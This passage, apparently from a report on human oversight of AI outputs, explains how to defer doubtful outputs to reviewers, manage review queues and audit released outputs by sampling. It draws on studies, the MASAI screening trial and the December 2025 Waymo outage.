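Developers often summarise a score's quality with the AUROC, the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. Scores with similar AUROCs can still differ in how many errors they catch at a given amount of review. On one set of problems, Gulati and Wunder's checker and probe had AUROCs of 0.873 and 0.858, but with 5% of the answers reviewed, the probe caught 40% of the errors and the checker 31%. The AUROC averages performance over every possible amount of review, so it gives as much weight to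 reviewing 80% of answers as to reviewing 5%. A company should therefore compare scores at the share of answers it can review.

### Keeping residual risk under a limit

A company may want to show that residual risk stays below some limit, such as 2%. It can do this with a sample of recent outputs that experts have labelled as right or wrong:

1. Before looking at the labels, list a few possible thresholds from strictest to loosest.
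2. For the strictest threshold, count how many of the labelled outputs the system would have released and how many of those were wrong.
3. Calculate a 95% upper limit on the true error rate, which allows for the chance that the sample was a lucky one.
4. If the upper limit is below 2%, try the next threshold. Stop at the first one that fails and use the last one that passed.

Suppose 500 of the labelled outputs would have been released at some threshold, and 4 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 0.8% and the upper limit is about 1.8%, so the threshold passes. With 5 errors, the upper limit would be about 2.1% and the threshold would fail. Lower risk limits require more labels. To show that residual risk is below 1%, a company needs at least 299 releasable outputs with no errors.

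The fixed order matters because if the company tried dozens of thresholds and kept whichever looked best, one would probably pass by luck. Even with the fixed order, there is up to a 5% chance of choosing a threshold that breaks the limit.

The method also assumes that future outputs will resemble the labelled ones, which may stop being true after a model update or a change in what customers ask. It limits only the average error rate, but a model can be far less accurate than it estimates on some groups of cases, as DiSorbo and Ju found. A company may therefore need separate limits for different kinds of case, especially for consequential outputs.

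### Calculating how many errors remain

A simple formula connects the errors that deferral selects to the errors it leaves behind:

**residual risk = π(1 − R) / (1 − b)**

Here π is the overall error rate, *R* is the share of errors that are in the reviewed set, and *b* is the share of outputs that people review. Gulati and Wunder prove the formula by counting. Out of *N* outputs, π*N* are wrong, and π*N*(1 − *R*) of those are unreviewed. Dividing by the (1 − *b*)*N* unreviewed outputs gives the formula.

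In the invented workload, 290 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and the 1,000 flagged outputs contain 200 of those errors. The error rate (π) is therefore 2.9%, the share of errors flagged (*R*) is 200/290, or about 69%, and the share of outputs flagged (*b*) is 10%. Residual risk is 0.029 × 0.31 / 0.9, or 1%, which matches a direct count of 90 errors among the 9,000 unreviewed outputs.

If the company had picked its 1,000 reviews at random, they would have contained about 10% of the errors, and residual risk would have stayed at 2.9%. The gain over random review comes entirely from how well the score separates errors from correct outputs.

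The formula counts the errors that reach a reviewer, whether or not the reviewer notices them. *R* is the share of errors that review removes only if reviewers correct every error that reaches them. If they caught 70%, they would miss 60 of the 200 errors in the reviewed set, and customers would receive 150 wrong outputs instead of 90.

Better selection of outputs for review reduces risk more when errors are common. In Gulati and Wunder's experiment, compared with the checker, the probe found an extra 11% of one model's errors and an extra 22% of another's. Residual risk fell by 2.0 percentage points for the first model but only 1.4 for the second, because the first made about three times as many errors.

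### When the person would also be wrong

A confidence score estimates whether the system is wrong, but deferral helps only if the person is more likely to be right. Learning-to-defer methods, which build on work by Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), take both into account. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) states the rule formally: each case goes to whoever has the lowest sum of expected loss from errors and consultation fee.

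Suppose a system reads invoices, an error costs $100 and a person's time costs $4 per invoice:

| Invoice | Chance the system is wrong | Chance the person is wrong | Expected cost if the system decides | Expected cost if the person decides |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Badly blurred scan | 40% | 38% | $40 | $42 |
| Unusual discount | 20% | 3% | $20 | $7 |

If the company can review only one invoice, deferring by confidence score would send the blurred scan to the person, because it has the lower score. The total expected cost of the two invoices would then be $62. Learning to defer would send the invoice with the discount instead, for a total of $47.

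The blurred invoice still has a 40% chance of being wrong, so it may need another safeguard, such as more information. Montreuil and colleagues extend the rule so that the system chooses both which cases to send to a person and what information to include. If a clearer scan costs $2 and cuts the person's error rate to 5%, sending the invoice with the new scan to the person has an expected cost of $11. More information is worth buying whenever it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs.

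To learn such a rule, a program needs past cases with the right answer, the system's answer and the person's answer. It learns a score for each option and gives more weight to the option that worked out better in each case. Montreuil and colleagues prove that the rule's choices approach the best possible ones as this training approaches its ideal result. In practice, good data about the reviewers may be harder to get than a good training method. People's accuracy depends on their experience and on how many cases they have just reviewed, so a rule learned from rested experts could send too many cases to tired novices.

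A model can retry a doubtful case before it goes to a person. Gulati and Wunder also had the models try some problems five more times and take the most common answer. For Llama 3.1, using the probe to pick the 10% of problems to repeat improved accuracy by 2.2 percentage points more than picking them at random. Repeating all 1,308 problems would have corrected 120 wrong answers but turned 28 right answers wrong.

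### Risk and review value

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) argues that companies should consider more than the chance of error when choosing which outputs to review. A very suspicious answer can be hard to correct if the reviewer has to work out what an ambiguous source meant, while a moderately suspicious one may contain a number that the reviewer can correct from a table in seconds. Some likely errors also do little harm. The paper therefore ranks answers by the chance of error, multiplied by how easily a reviewer could fix the error and how serious it would be, and divided by the cost of the review. These quantities are close to those in *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, but the paper uses them to decide which reviews come first.

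They tested the idea on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. Half of the answers contained planted errors, such as a changed number or a claim that went beyond the evidence. The rankings by risk and by review value used the same risk estimates, and at most 144 answers could be reviewed.

| Order of review | Wrong answers left unreviewed | Wrong answers left unreviewed or unfixable |
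|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| By risk | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| By review value | 60.0% | 71.6% |

Both rankings filled almost all of the 144 review places with wrong answers, so they selected nearly the same number. There were 360 wrong answers in total, so any ranking would have left at least 60% of them unreviewed. However, the review-value ranking selected about 102 errors that reviewers could fix with the available evidence, compared with 43 for the risk ranking.

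This advantage depends on how the test defines success. An error counted as removed only if a fixed rule could correct it from the evidence. A real reviewer can also reject an answer without knowing the right one, which may be enough to prevent harm. When the planted errors were weighted by seriousness, the review-value ranking left 67% unreviewed, compared with 55% under the risk ranking. It also left every claim with an overstated scope unreviewed, because those errors were hard to fix.

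The test also used artificial errors, and Park and colleagues set by hand the values for how fixable each type was. When they raised the inputs to those values by 0.2, the advantage of ranking by review value disappeared. It also shrank when errors were rarer. With 5% of answers wrong, both rankings left about 16% of the wrong answers unreviewed. The share of wrong answers that were either unreviewed or unfixable was 55% when ranking by review value and 63% when ranking by risk.

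The argument is strongest where reviewers have to supply a correct answer, for instance when a customer needs a figure the same day. If reviewers can block a doubtful payment instead, a likely error is worth reviewing even when they can't correct it.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest field evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial in which AI support cut radiologists' reading by 44%. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as is normally done in European programmes. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the others.

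*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported radiologists' workload and the cancers they detected. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, which added interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening, and they are the closest measure of what screening missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number in each group.

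| Result | AI group | Control group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's goal of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, but it didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

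Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, examined the first 40,000 women in the AI group. The 7% with the top risk score had 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. Among the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, radiologists found only six cancers.

The extra detections may have come from other help the AI gave the radiologists rather than from deferral. The radiologists could see the risk score, and after reading a higher-risk image without marks, they looked at the suspicious areas the software had marked. The trial can't separate the effect of these aids from the effect of assigning the second reader by risk. It also used a single AI system, and one unit of mostly experienced radiologists read all the images.

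MASAI is good evidence that a risk score can decide which cases need a second check. But a radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test releasing results that nobody had read.

### Confident errors never reach a person

The main weakness of deferral is that it misses errors the system is confident about. Earlier studies of the AI used in MASAI had shown signs of this. According to Lång and colleagues, 87–90% of the cancers detected at screening in those studies had the top risk score, but only 45% of interval cancers did. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would not have had a second reader. Many of them may not have been visible at the time, so a second reader would not have found them all.

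Language models also make confident errors, and these can persist across runs. For 28% of the science questions Ding examined, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every student's run, even though the students wrote their own prompts. Asking the model again or rewording the question would not have exposed these errors.

In the invented workload, unflagged errors cost $19,620 a day, mostly because of the 9 consequential ones. Deferring more outputs would catch some of these errors, but only if wrong outputs score at least slightly lower than right ones. When almost every answer has a confidence above 90%, as with GPT-5.6-sol, the company may have to review a large share of its outputs to find a few more errors.

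The company may not notice the problem either. Its reviewers see only deferred cases, so it learns how often doubtful outputs are wrong but not how often confident ones are. If an update made the assistant confidently wrong about refunds, it would defer fewer refund decisions and might appear to have improved. To find such errors, people have to check some of the outputs the assistant is sure about, for instance by random sampling.

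A company can also defer outputs, as Dayos does, based on what is at stake, regardless of how confident the system is. In the invented workload, sending every consequential output to reviewers would show them the 9 confident errors, but the extra cases could lower their catch rate enough to cancel the gain.

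## Queues: deferral when reviewers are scarce

A fixed threshold determines which cases go to a person, but not how many arrive in an hour or whether anyone is free to review them. When all the reviewers are busy, each deferred case delays those behind it, and that delay may matter much more than the time the reviewer spends on the case.

In the invented workload, the system flags 1,000 outputs a day. Suppose the company defers all of them to a team that can handle 1,050. If a confusing new returns policy raises the number of flagged outputs by 10%, the team receives 1,100 cases a day and its backlog grows by 50 a day until the company changes the threshold or adds staff.

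### How waits grow near full capacity

Waits become long well before a team reaches its limit. A reviewer who averages three minutes per case can handle 20 an hour. If cases arrive at random and some take longer than others, the standard formula for the average wait in hours is λ / (μ(μ − λ)), where λ is the number of cases arriving per hour and μ is the number the reviewer can handle per hour, here 20.

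| Cases arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average wait before review starts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 19.8 | 99% | almost 5 hours |

For a reviewer who can handle about 20 cases an hour, going from 10 new cases an hour to 16 adds nine minutes to the average wait, while going from 18 to 19 adds half an hour. This happens because a reviewer can't use idle time to work on cases that haven't arrived yet. When several cases then arrive together, a reviewer who gets 19 new cases an hour can reduce the backlog by only about one case an hour. A larger team sharing one queue has shorter waits when its reviewers are equally busy, but its waits also rise steeply near full capacity.

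### A threshold that depends on the backlog

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out how the threshold should change as the queue grows. Their model repeats three steps:

1. A question arrives, and a language model produces an answer with a confidence level.
2. The system either releases the answer or adds the question to a queue for human experts.
3. Before the next question, the experts finish some of the waiting cases, or none. The new backlog is the old one, plus the question if the system deferred it, minus the cases the experts finished.

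The company pays an error cost for each wrong answer it releases, an expert cost for each question it defers, and a holding cost each round for every case in the queue.

The best policy is to defer a question when the expected error cost (*p* × *L* in the earlier rule) exceeds the marginal cost of deferral, which is the expert cost plus the expected increase in future costs from adding one more case to the queue. That increase grows with the backlog, so when the queue is long, the system should release some answers that it would have deferred at a quieter time.

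The paper's main experiments set the error cost at 1, the expert cost at 0.25 and the holding cost at 0.03 per round, and gave the experts a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round. If nobody ever had to wait, Chow's rule would apply and the system would defer any answer with more than a 25% chance of being wrong. With a queue, the calculation is simplest for the last question of a run, because no later questions can be held up:

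**marginal cost of deferral = 0.25 + 0.03 × ((*b* + 1) / 0.35 − 1)**

Here *b* is the number of cases already waiting. The experts need (*b* + 1) / 0.35 rounds on average to finish those cases and the new one, and the new case incurs no holding cost in the round when it arrives.

| Cases already waiting | Defer if the chance of error is above |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 31% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 7 | 91% |

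The system would send an answer with a 50% chance of being wrong to an expert if two cases were waiting, but would release it if four were. Earlier in a run, a deferred question can also delay later ones, and the deferral threshold never falls below 31%.

The queue in these experiments held at most eight cases. Once it was full, the system released every answer, however doubtful. That may be acceptable for a question about opening hours, but not for closing a customer's account, where the company would need a safe fallback.

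### Why the algorithm is pessimistic

The rule depends on how often answers at each confidence level are right. Saketos and colleagues assume that the system starts without these rates and has to estimate them from the experts' reviews. Nobody checks the answers it releases, so those provide no labels. A deferred question provides a label only after it reaches the front of the queue and an expert answers it.

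This makes early overestimates of accuracy dangerous. Suppose answers at some confidence level are right 60% of the time, but the first three that experts review are all right, which has about a 22% chance. A system that relied on the average so far would estimate 100% accuracy and release every later answer at that level. It would then get no more labels, apart from any still in the queue, so the error might never be corrected. An underestimate is easier to correct because it makes the system defer more questions, which provides the labels needed to revise the estimate.

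The paper's algorithm, KL-PBD, estimates accuracy as the lowest value that is still plausible given the labels so far. The estimate starts at 0%. In a run of 100,000 questions, three correct answers out of three raise it to only about 1%. It would take 39 correct answers in a row for the estimate to pass 69%, the accuracy above which the best policy never defers.

This pessimism doesn't always lead to more deferral. If the algorithm predicts that many future answers will be wrong, it also predicts a busy queue, which raises the marginal penalty for deferring the current question. It can therefore release an answer that the best policy would defer.

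### Tests of the algorithm

Saketos and colleagues measured regret, the extra loss compared with a policy that knew the true accuracies from the start. They proved that KL-PBD's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions if the accuracies aren't too close to the thresholds. Going from 10,000 questions to 100,000 would then raise the leading term by about a quarter. In the worst case, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so the same increase would roughly triple it. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better in general.

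In the experiments, two small Qwen3 models answered two sets of maths problems and one set of medical exam questions. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the number of matching answers gave the confidence level. On the medical questions, confidence was nearly useless as a guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers matched, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

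A simpler method, which treated the share of matching answers as the true accuracy, was competitive with KL-PBD on the maths problems. On the medical questions, its regret was 20 to 65 times that of KL-PBD+, a less cautious version of the algorithm. KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and question set, as little as a quarter of KL-PBD's. Some pessimism is therefore useful, but KL-PBD was more pessimistic than necessary.

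Algorithms that accounted for the queue did no better than those that didn't when experts could answer each deferred question before the next one arrived. When experts were slower, the algorithms that accounted for the queue generally did much better.

No human reviewers took part in these experiments, and the model assumes that experts are always right. Real reviewers miss errors, and a missed error would be recorded as a correct answer. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, a confidence level with a 40% error rate will appear to have a 28% error rate. The company can still use that figure to decide whether to defer, because a review can prevent only the errors that the reviewer catches. But the company would underestimate how many wrong answers it releases. If reviewers caught fewer errors when tired, the system would appear to become more accurate.

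The model also assumes that each question's confidence level is independent of the previous one's. Doubtful questions can still arrive close together by chance, but the model leaves out any single event that could make hundreds of answers doubtful at once.

### Several reviewers with workload limits

Other methods limit each reviewer's workload but don't model how long cases wait for review. Saketos and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Alves and colleagues that assigns cases to several experts, each with a workload limit, using the experts' error rates estimated from past data.

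*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) estimates those error rates as the work goes on. Each person or AI model gets a fixed long-run share of the cases, such as 10% for a human expert and 90% for a model. The best policy assigns each case to the person or model with the highest expected accuracy minus a penalty for using scarce capacity, called a "shadow price".

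Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time on two cases, while the model is right 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. Subtracting a shadow price of 20 points from the expert's accuracy gives the expert a score of 75 on both cases. The model has no shadow price, so its scores stay at 90 and 60, and it gets the first case while the expert gets the second. A higher shadow price would reserve the expert for cases where the expert's advantage is larger.

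The system adjusts the penalty for choosing each person or model using a running count of how far they are over their share. For an expert with a 10% share, each case assigned adds 0.9 to the count and each case sent elsewhere subtracts 0.1, but the count never falls below zero. The paper calls this count a "virtual queue", although no cases wait in it. In tests with human annotators and AI models, this approach was more accurate than assigning cases at random in the same proportions.

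These methods suit a company dividing a steady flow of work among people with different skills, but they are less suited to sudden surges. A limit of 1,000 cases a day does not prevent overload if 600 arrive in one hour, although the running count would make the system somewhat less likely to send them to the same person. Wu, Kher and Smyth's main setting also assumes that the right answer becomes known immediately after each decision, whoever made it.

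### The Waymo outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes defer to a remote employee, asking for confirmation that it is safe to cross and waiting for the answer. On an ordinary day, the answer usually comes quickly.

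According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the state regulator. It detected the first dark signals at noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for replies, which added to the traffic. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

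The 829 Waymo cars that operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo says some of the stops were due to congestion or other drivers rather than dark signals.

The city's transport agency described the outage's effects in its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). It counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles. A stopped Waymo also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. The agency warns that its records probably miss many incidents and that the cars' effects are hard to separate from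 those of the outage.

A queue also formed on the phone line that emergency services use to get Waymo cars moved. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The agency reports a smaller failure in June 2025, when five calls took 38 minutes without an effective response.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they started having trouble. The city's records support an earlier suspension. A Waymo was blocking traffic when firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 pm, and dispatchers' calls began hours before the service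 stopped. Waymo had started to bring cars back at about 3 pm, but it did so because of power cuts at its own facilities.

How Waymo managed its queue may also have made the delays worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. Smith speculated that poor sorting and assignment of requests could cause "spiraling delays" beyond those caused by a lack of staff.

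### Uncertain cases arrive together

The power cut made hundreds of cars uncertain at the same time and for the same reason, so average reviewer capacity doesn't reliably predict what happens on such a day.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Nobody outside the industry can tell how busy these staff are. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, declined to tell US Senator Ed Markey how often their remote staff intervene.

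A surge in requests could quickly exceed such a team's capacity, as these invented request rates illustrate. If each of the 3,000 cars sent one request an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, the requests would keep 25 of the 70 staff busy. If 800 cars then entered a blackout and each sent a request every five minutes, those cars would need 80 staff and the other 2,200 would need another 18, leaving the team 28 people short.

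Office systems can have similar surges. An airline's assistant might answer most refund questions confidently until a storm cancels 200 flights and thousands of customers ask about a situation that its help pages don't cover. A company can look for this risk in its records by comparing the number of deferrals in the busiest hour with the number reviewers can handle in an hour, and checking whether many of those cases had a common cause.

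When cases share a cause, one human decision may settle many of them. Waymo can now flag a blackout to all its cars in an area, which explains the dark signals and reduces the number of requests. The airline could have one manager set the refund policy for the storm and give it to the assistant, instead of having staff answer the same question thousands of times. A mistake in that decision would affect every case, so it deserves a more careful review than a single reply would get.

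### What changed after the outage

Waymo also added alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can react sooner. It said it had set up its confirmation checks out of caution when the service was new. It was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet so that cars would cross "more decisively" during outages. This change resembles the rule in Saketos and colleagues' model that the system should defer less when deferral causes congestion. Whether the change is safe depends on how often the confirmations prevented a mistake. Waymo did not say in either of its accounts of the outage how often staff told a car not to cross.

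At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a new system for prioritising problems. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars, how long stopped cars had blocked traffic, or when it would increase capacity.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for driverless cars in April 2026. Since 1 July, companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds (California Assembly Transportation Committee, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). This limit does not apply to the cars' own requests for help.

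Companies must also report when a car gets stuck in traffic and whether several of their cars were stuck at once. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. On Waymo's figures, this rule would exclude more than 96% of the long stops during the outage, including any in which a car waited several minutes for a reply and then drove on. The reports could therefore miss much of the delay that an overloaded queue causes.

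The state's Public Utilities Commission had asked Waymo about the outage as part of a wider review of its rules. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision from that review, covers permits, airports and new vehicle types, and its findings of fact do not mention the outage. In July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during emergencies and major events, after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic*, 2026). It is unclear whether a backlog of requests contributed to the gridlock.

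## Random sampling: checking a share of what was released

A company that reviews only deferred outputs learns little about the ones its system is confident in. Random sampling fills this gap because an error made with high confidence is as likely to reach a reviewer as one made with low confidence.

Factories have used random sampling for about a century. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests a random sample from a batch and rejects the whole batch if too many items are defective. Similarly, when software sorts documents for a lawsuit, lawyers read a random sample of the documents it discarded. If 15 of 1,500 sampled documents are relevant, the software probably missed about 1,000 in a pile of 100,000.

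### What sampling measures and what it leaves unprotected

Suppose the company in the invented workload releases all 10,000 outputs and then reviews 1,000 at random. On average, the sample contains 29 of the 290 errors, which lets the company estimate its overall error rate of 2.9%. It can also sample only the 9,000 outputs that the system didn't flag. A random 1,000 of those would contain about 10 errors, so the company can estimate the 1% risk that would remain if people reviewed every flagged output.

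Gulati and Wunder prove a formula for residual risk that depends on the overall error rate and the share of errors that reach reviewers. Deferred cases alone are not enough to determine either one.

Sampling does little to correct outputs outside the sample. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see, they find about 20 of the 290 in total, and nobody knows which other outputs are wrong. Checking the sample before release would stop 7% of all errors, while checking the 1,000 flagged outputs would stop 48%.

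The benefit of sampling therefore depends on what staff do with the results. They might rewrite a help page that caused several errors, or change the threshold for deferral. They can also use one error to find others. If a reviewer at Air Canada had seen a chatbot reply wrongly saying that customers could claim bereavement fares after travel, staff could have searched for every reply with the same advice and contacted the customers who received it.

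### How many checks are enough

The usual margin of error for a random sample is:

**1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)**

Here *p* is the share of checked outputs that are wrong and *n* is the number checked. For 29 errors in 1,000 checks, the estimated error rate is 2.9% and the margin is about 1 percentage point, so the range is 1.9% to 3.9%. About 95% of ranges calculated this way contain the true rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

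The total number of outputs hardly affects the precision of a random sample. A sample of 1,000 gives almost the same precision for 10 million outputs as for 10,000. At three minutes per output, checking the sample takes 50 hours in either case.

The formula fails when reviewers find no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. In that case, the "rule of three" says that the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* checks, or 1% after 300 checks. If 1% of outputs were wrong, the chance of picking 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a higher error rate is unlikely.

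Sampling for rare but serious errors takes far more checks. To show that an assistant closes the wrong customer's account less than once in 10,000 attempts, a company needs about 30,000 checks that find no such error. At three minutes and $4 per review, these would take 1,500 hours and cost $120,000. The workload has only 1,000 consequential outputs a day, so staff would have to check all of them for a month. For errors this rare and serious, a company needs a safeguard that applies to every output.

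Many companies watch a running error rate, and the more often they check it, the more likely the calculated range is to miss the true rate at least once. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 audits of 3,000 cases each and recalculated the range after every case. The ordinary 95% range contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a method designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%, but its ranges were wider. It also assumes that the system stays the same, so a company has to start a new count after a model update.

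### Correcting for errors that reviewers miss

These calculations assume that reviewers are always right. If they catch only 70% of errors, they find about 20 of the 29 in the sample, and the company estimates an error rate of 2% instead of 2.9%. They would also need about 43,000 clean checks, instead of 30,000, to rule out a one-in-10,000 error.

A company that knows the catch rate can correct the estimate by dividing by it: 2.03% / 0.7 = 2.9%. Reviewers may also mark correct outputs as wrong, which pushes the estimate up. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive a correction for both kinds of mistake. In terms of error rates, it is:

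**true error rate = (observed error rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)**

Here *d* is the catch rate and *f* is the share of correct outputs that reviewers mark as wrong. Even a small *f* matters when errors are rare. If *f* is 1%, reviewers wrongly mark about 10 of the 971 correct outputs in the sample and miss 9 errors. The company would then report an error rate of 3%, which is nearly right only because the two kinds of mistake happen to roughly cancel. Having a second person confirm each reported error would remove many of these false alarms and take only about 30 extra reviews.

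To use the correction, a company has to estimate the catch rate. One way is double review, in which two people check the same sample without seeing each other's answers. Suppose each finds 20 errors, and 14 of them are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 14 of the 20 errors the first reviewer found, which suggests a catch rate of 70%. The 20 errors the second reviewer found are then about 70% of the total, so the sample contains about 29. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from the number of animals they catch twice.

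Double review works only if the two people miss different errors. Suppose 10 of the 29 errors are invented policies plausible enough that neither reviewer notices them, and each reviewer finds the other 19. Their lists match, so the company concludes that reviewers catch everything and that the error rate is 1.9%.

Planted errors avoid this problem because the company knows where they are. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 61% and 79%. An observed error rate of 2.03% then implies a true rate between 2.6% and 3.3%, before allowing for chance in the original sample. Choi and colleagues point out that a larger sample of outputs doesn't remove the uncertainty about reviewers. The company needs more cases with a known answer to do that.

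The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones, and they have to be rare. Adding 100 of them to a sample of 1,000 would raise the share of errors from 3% to 12%. People catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, as the radiologists did with cancers, so the company would probably overestimate the everyday catch rate. It can reduce this by spreading the planted errors over several weeks.

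### Checking high-stakes and doubtful outputs more often

A simple random sample consists mostly of routine outputs. In the invented workload, only about 100 of 1,000 checks would cover consequential outputs, and they would find about 3 errors. The margin of error for that group would be 3.3 points around a rate of 2.9%, which is too wide to be useful.

In stratified sampling, the company divides the outputs into groups and samples each one separately. If the company checks 500 consequential outputs and 500 routine ones, the margin of error for the consequential group falls to 1.5 points. The margin for the overall rate rises from 1.0 to 1.3 points, but that is a reasonable trade-off when consequential errors cause most of the loss.

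The company then has to weight each group by its share of all outputs. Suppose it checks 500 flagged and 500 unflagged outputs and finds 100 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. Pooling the two groups gives an error rate of 10.5%, which is far too high because half of the checks went to a group that makes up a tenth of the outputs. The weighted rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%.

Stratified sampling works even when confidence scores are badly calibrated, because the scores only sort outputs into groups. Choi and colleagues tested this on 8,000 multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.5 had answered with 80.5% accuracy, simulating 5,000 audits for each way of dividing the checks among confidence groups. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points when each group received checks in proportion to its size. It was 4.56 points when all groups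 received the same number, because most answers were in one or two groups and these received too few checks. The standard formula gives an error of about 2.8 points for simple random sampling, so stratifying helped only when checks were allocated in proportion to group size.

A company can also give doubtful outputs a higher chance of selection. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) set each output's chance in proportion to the model's uncertainty. To correct for the uneven selection, each error found counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection, so an error that had a 5% chance counts as 20 errors. The method also uses the model's predictions for cases that nobody checks. In some of their experiments, it needed over 80% fewer human labels than a method without a model.

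This can backfire if the model is confidently wrong. The table shows four ways to divide 1,000 checks between the workload's 1,000 flagged and 9,000 unflagged outputs, assuming reviewers make no mistakes.

| Division of the checks | Flagged outputs checked | Other outputs checked | Margin of error for the overall rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In proportion to group size | 100 | 900 | ±1.0 points |
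| Almost all on flagged outputs | 910 | 90 | ±1.9 points |
| Halfway between those two | 505 | 495 | ±0.9 points |
| Best possible | 309 | 691 | ±0.8 points |

When reviewers spend almost all their checks on flagged outputs, each error they find among the 90 unflagged outputs they check represents 100 errors, which adds one percentage point to the estimated overall error rate. About 40% of the time, they would find no errors among those 90, and the company would estimate a rate of about 2%. If they found two, the estimate would be about 4%.

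*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) addresses this by mixing uncertainty-based selection with uniform random selection. The method estimates how well the uncertainty scores predict errors and moves towards uniform selection when they predict poorly. In a test on survey data about approval of a presidential candidate, using a model trained on very little data, selection by uncertainty did worse than uniform selection, and the mixture did better than either. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same weakness by learning from data how to turn uncertainty scores into selection probabilities.

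### Combining a few human checks with many model predictions

An AI checker can grade every output cheaply, but its error count may be far off. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, uses a random sample of human checks to measure and remove the checker's bias. In the invented workload, it might work like this:

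1. The checker grades all 10,000 outputs and marks 4% of them as wrong.
2. People check a random 1,000 and find 29 errors. The checker marked 40 of the same 1,000, so it overstates the error rate by 11 in 1,000, or 1.1 percentage points.
3. The company subtracts the overstatement: 4% − 1.1% = 2.9%.

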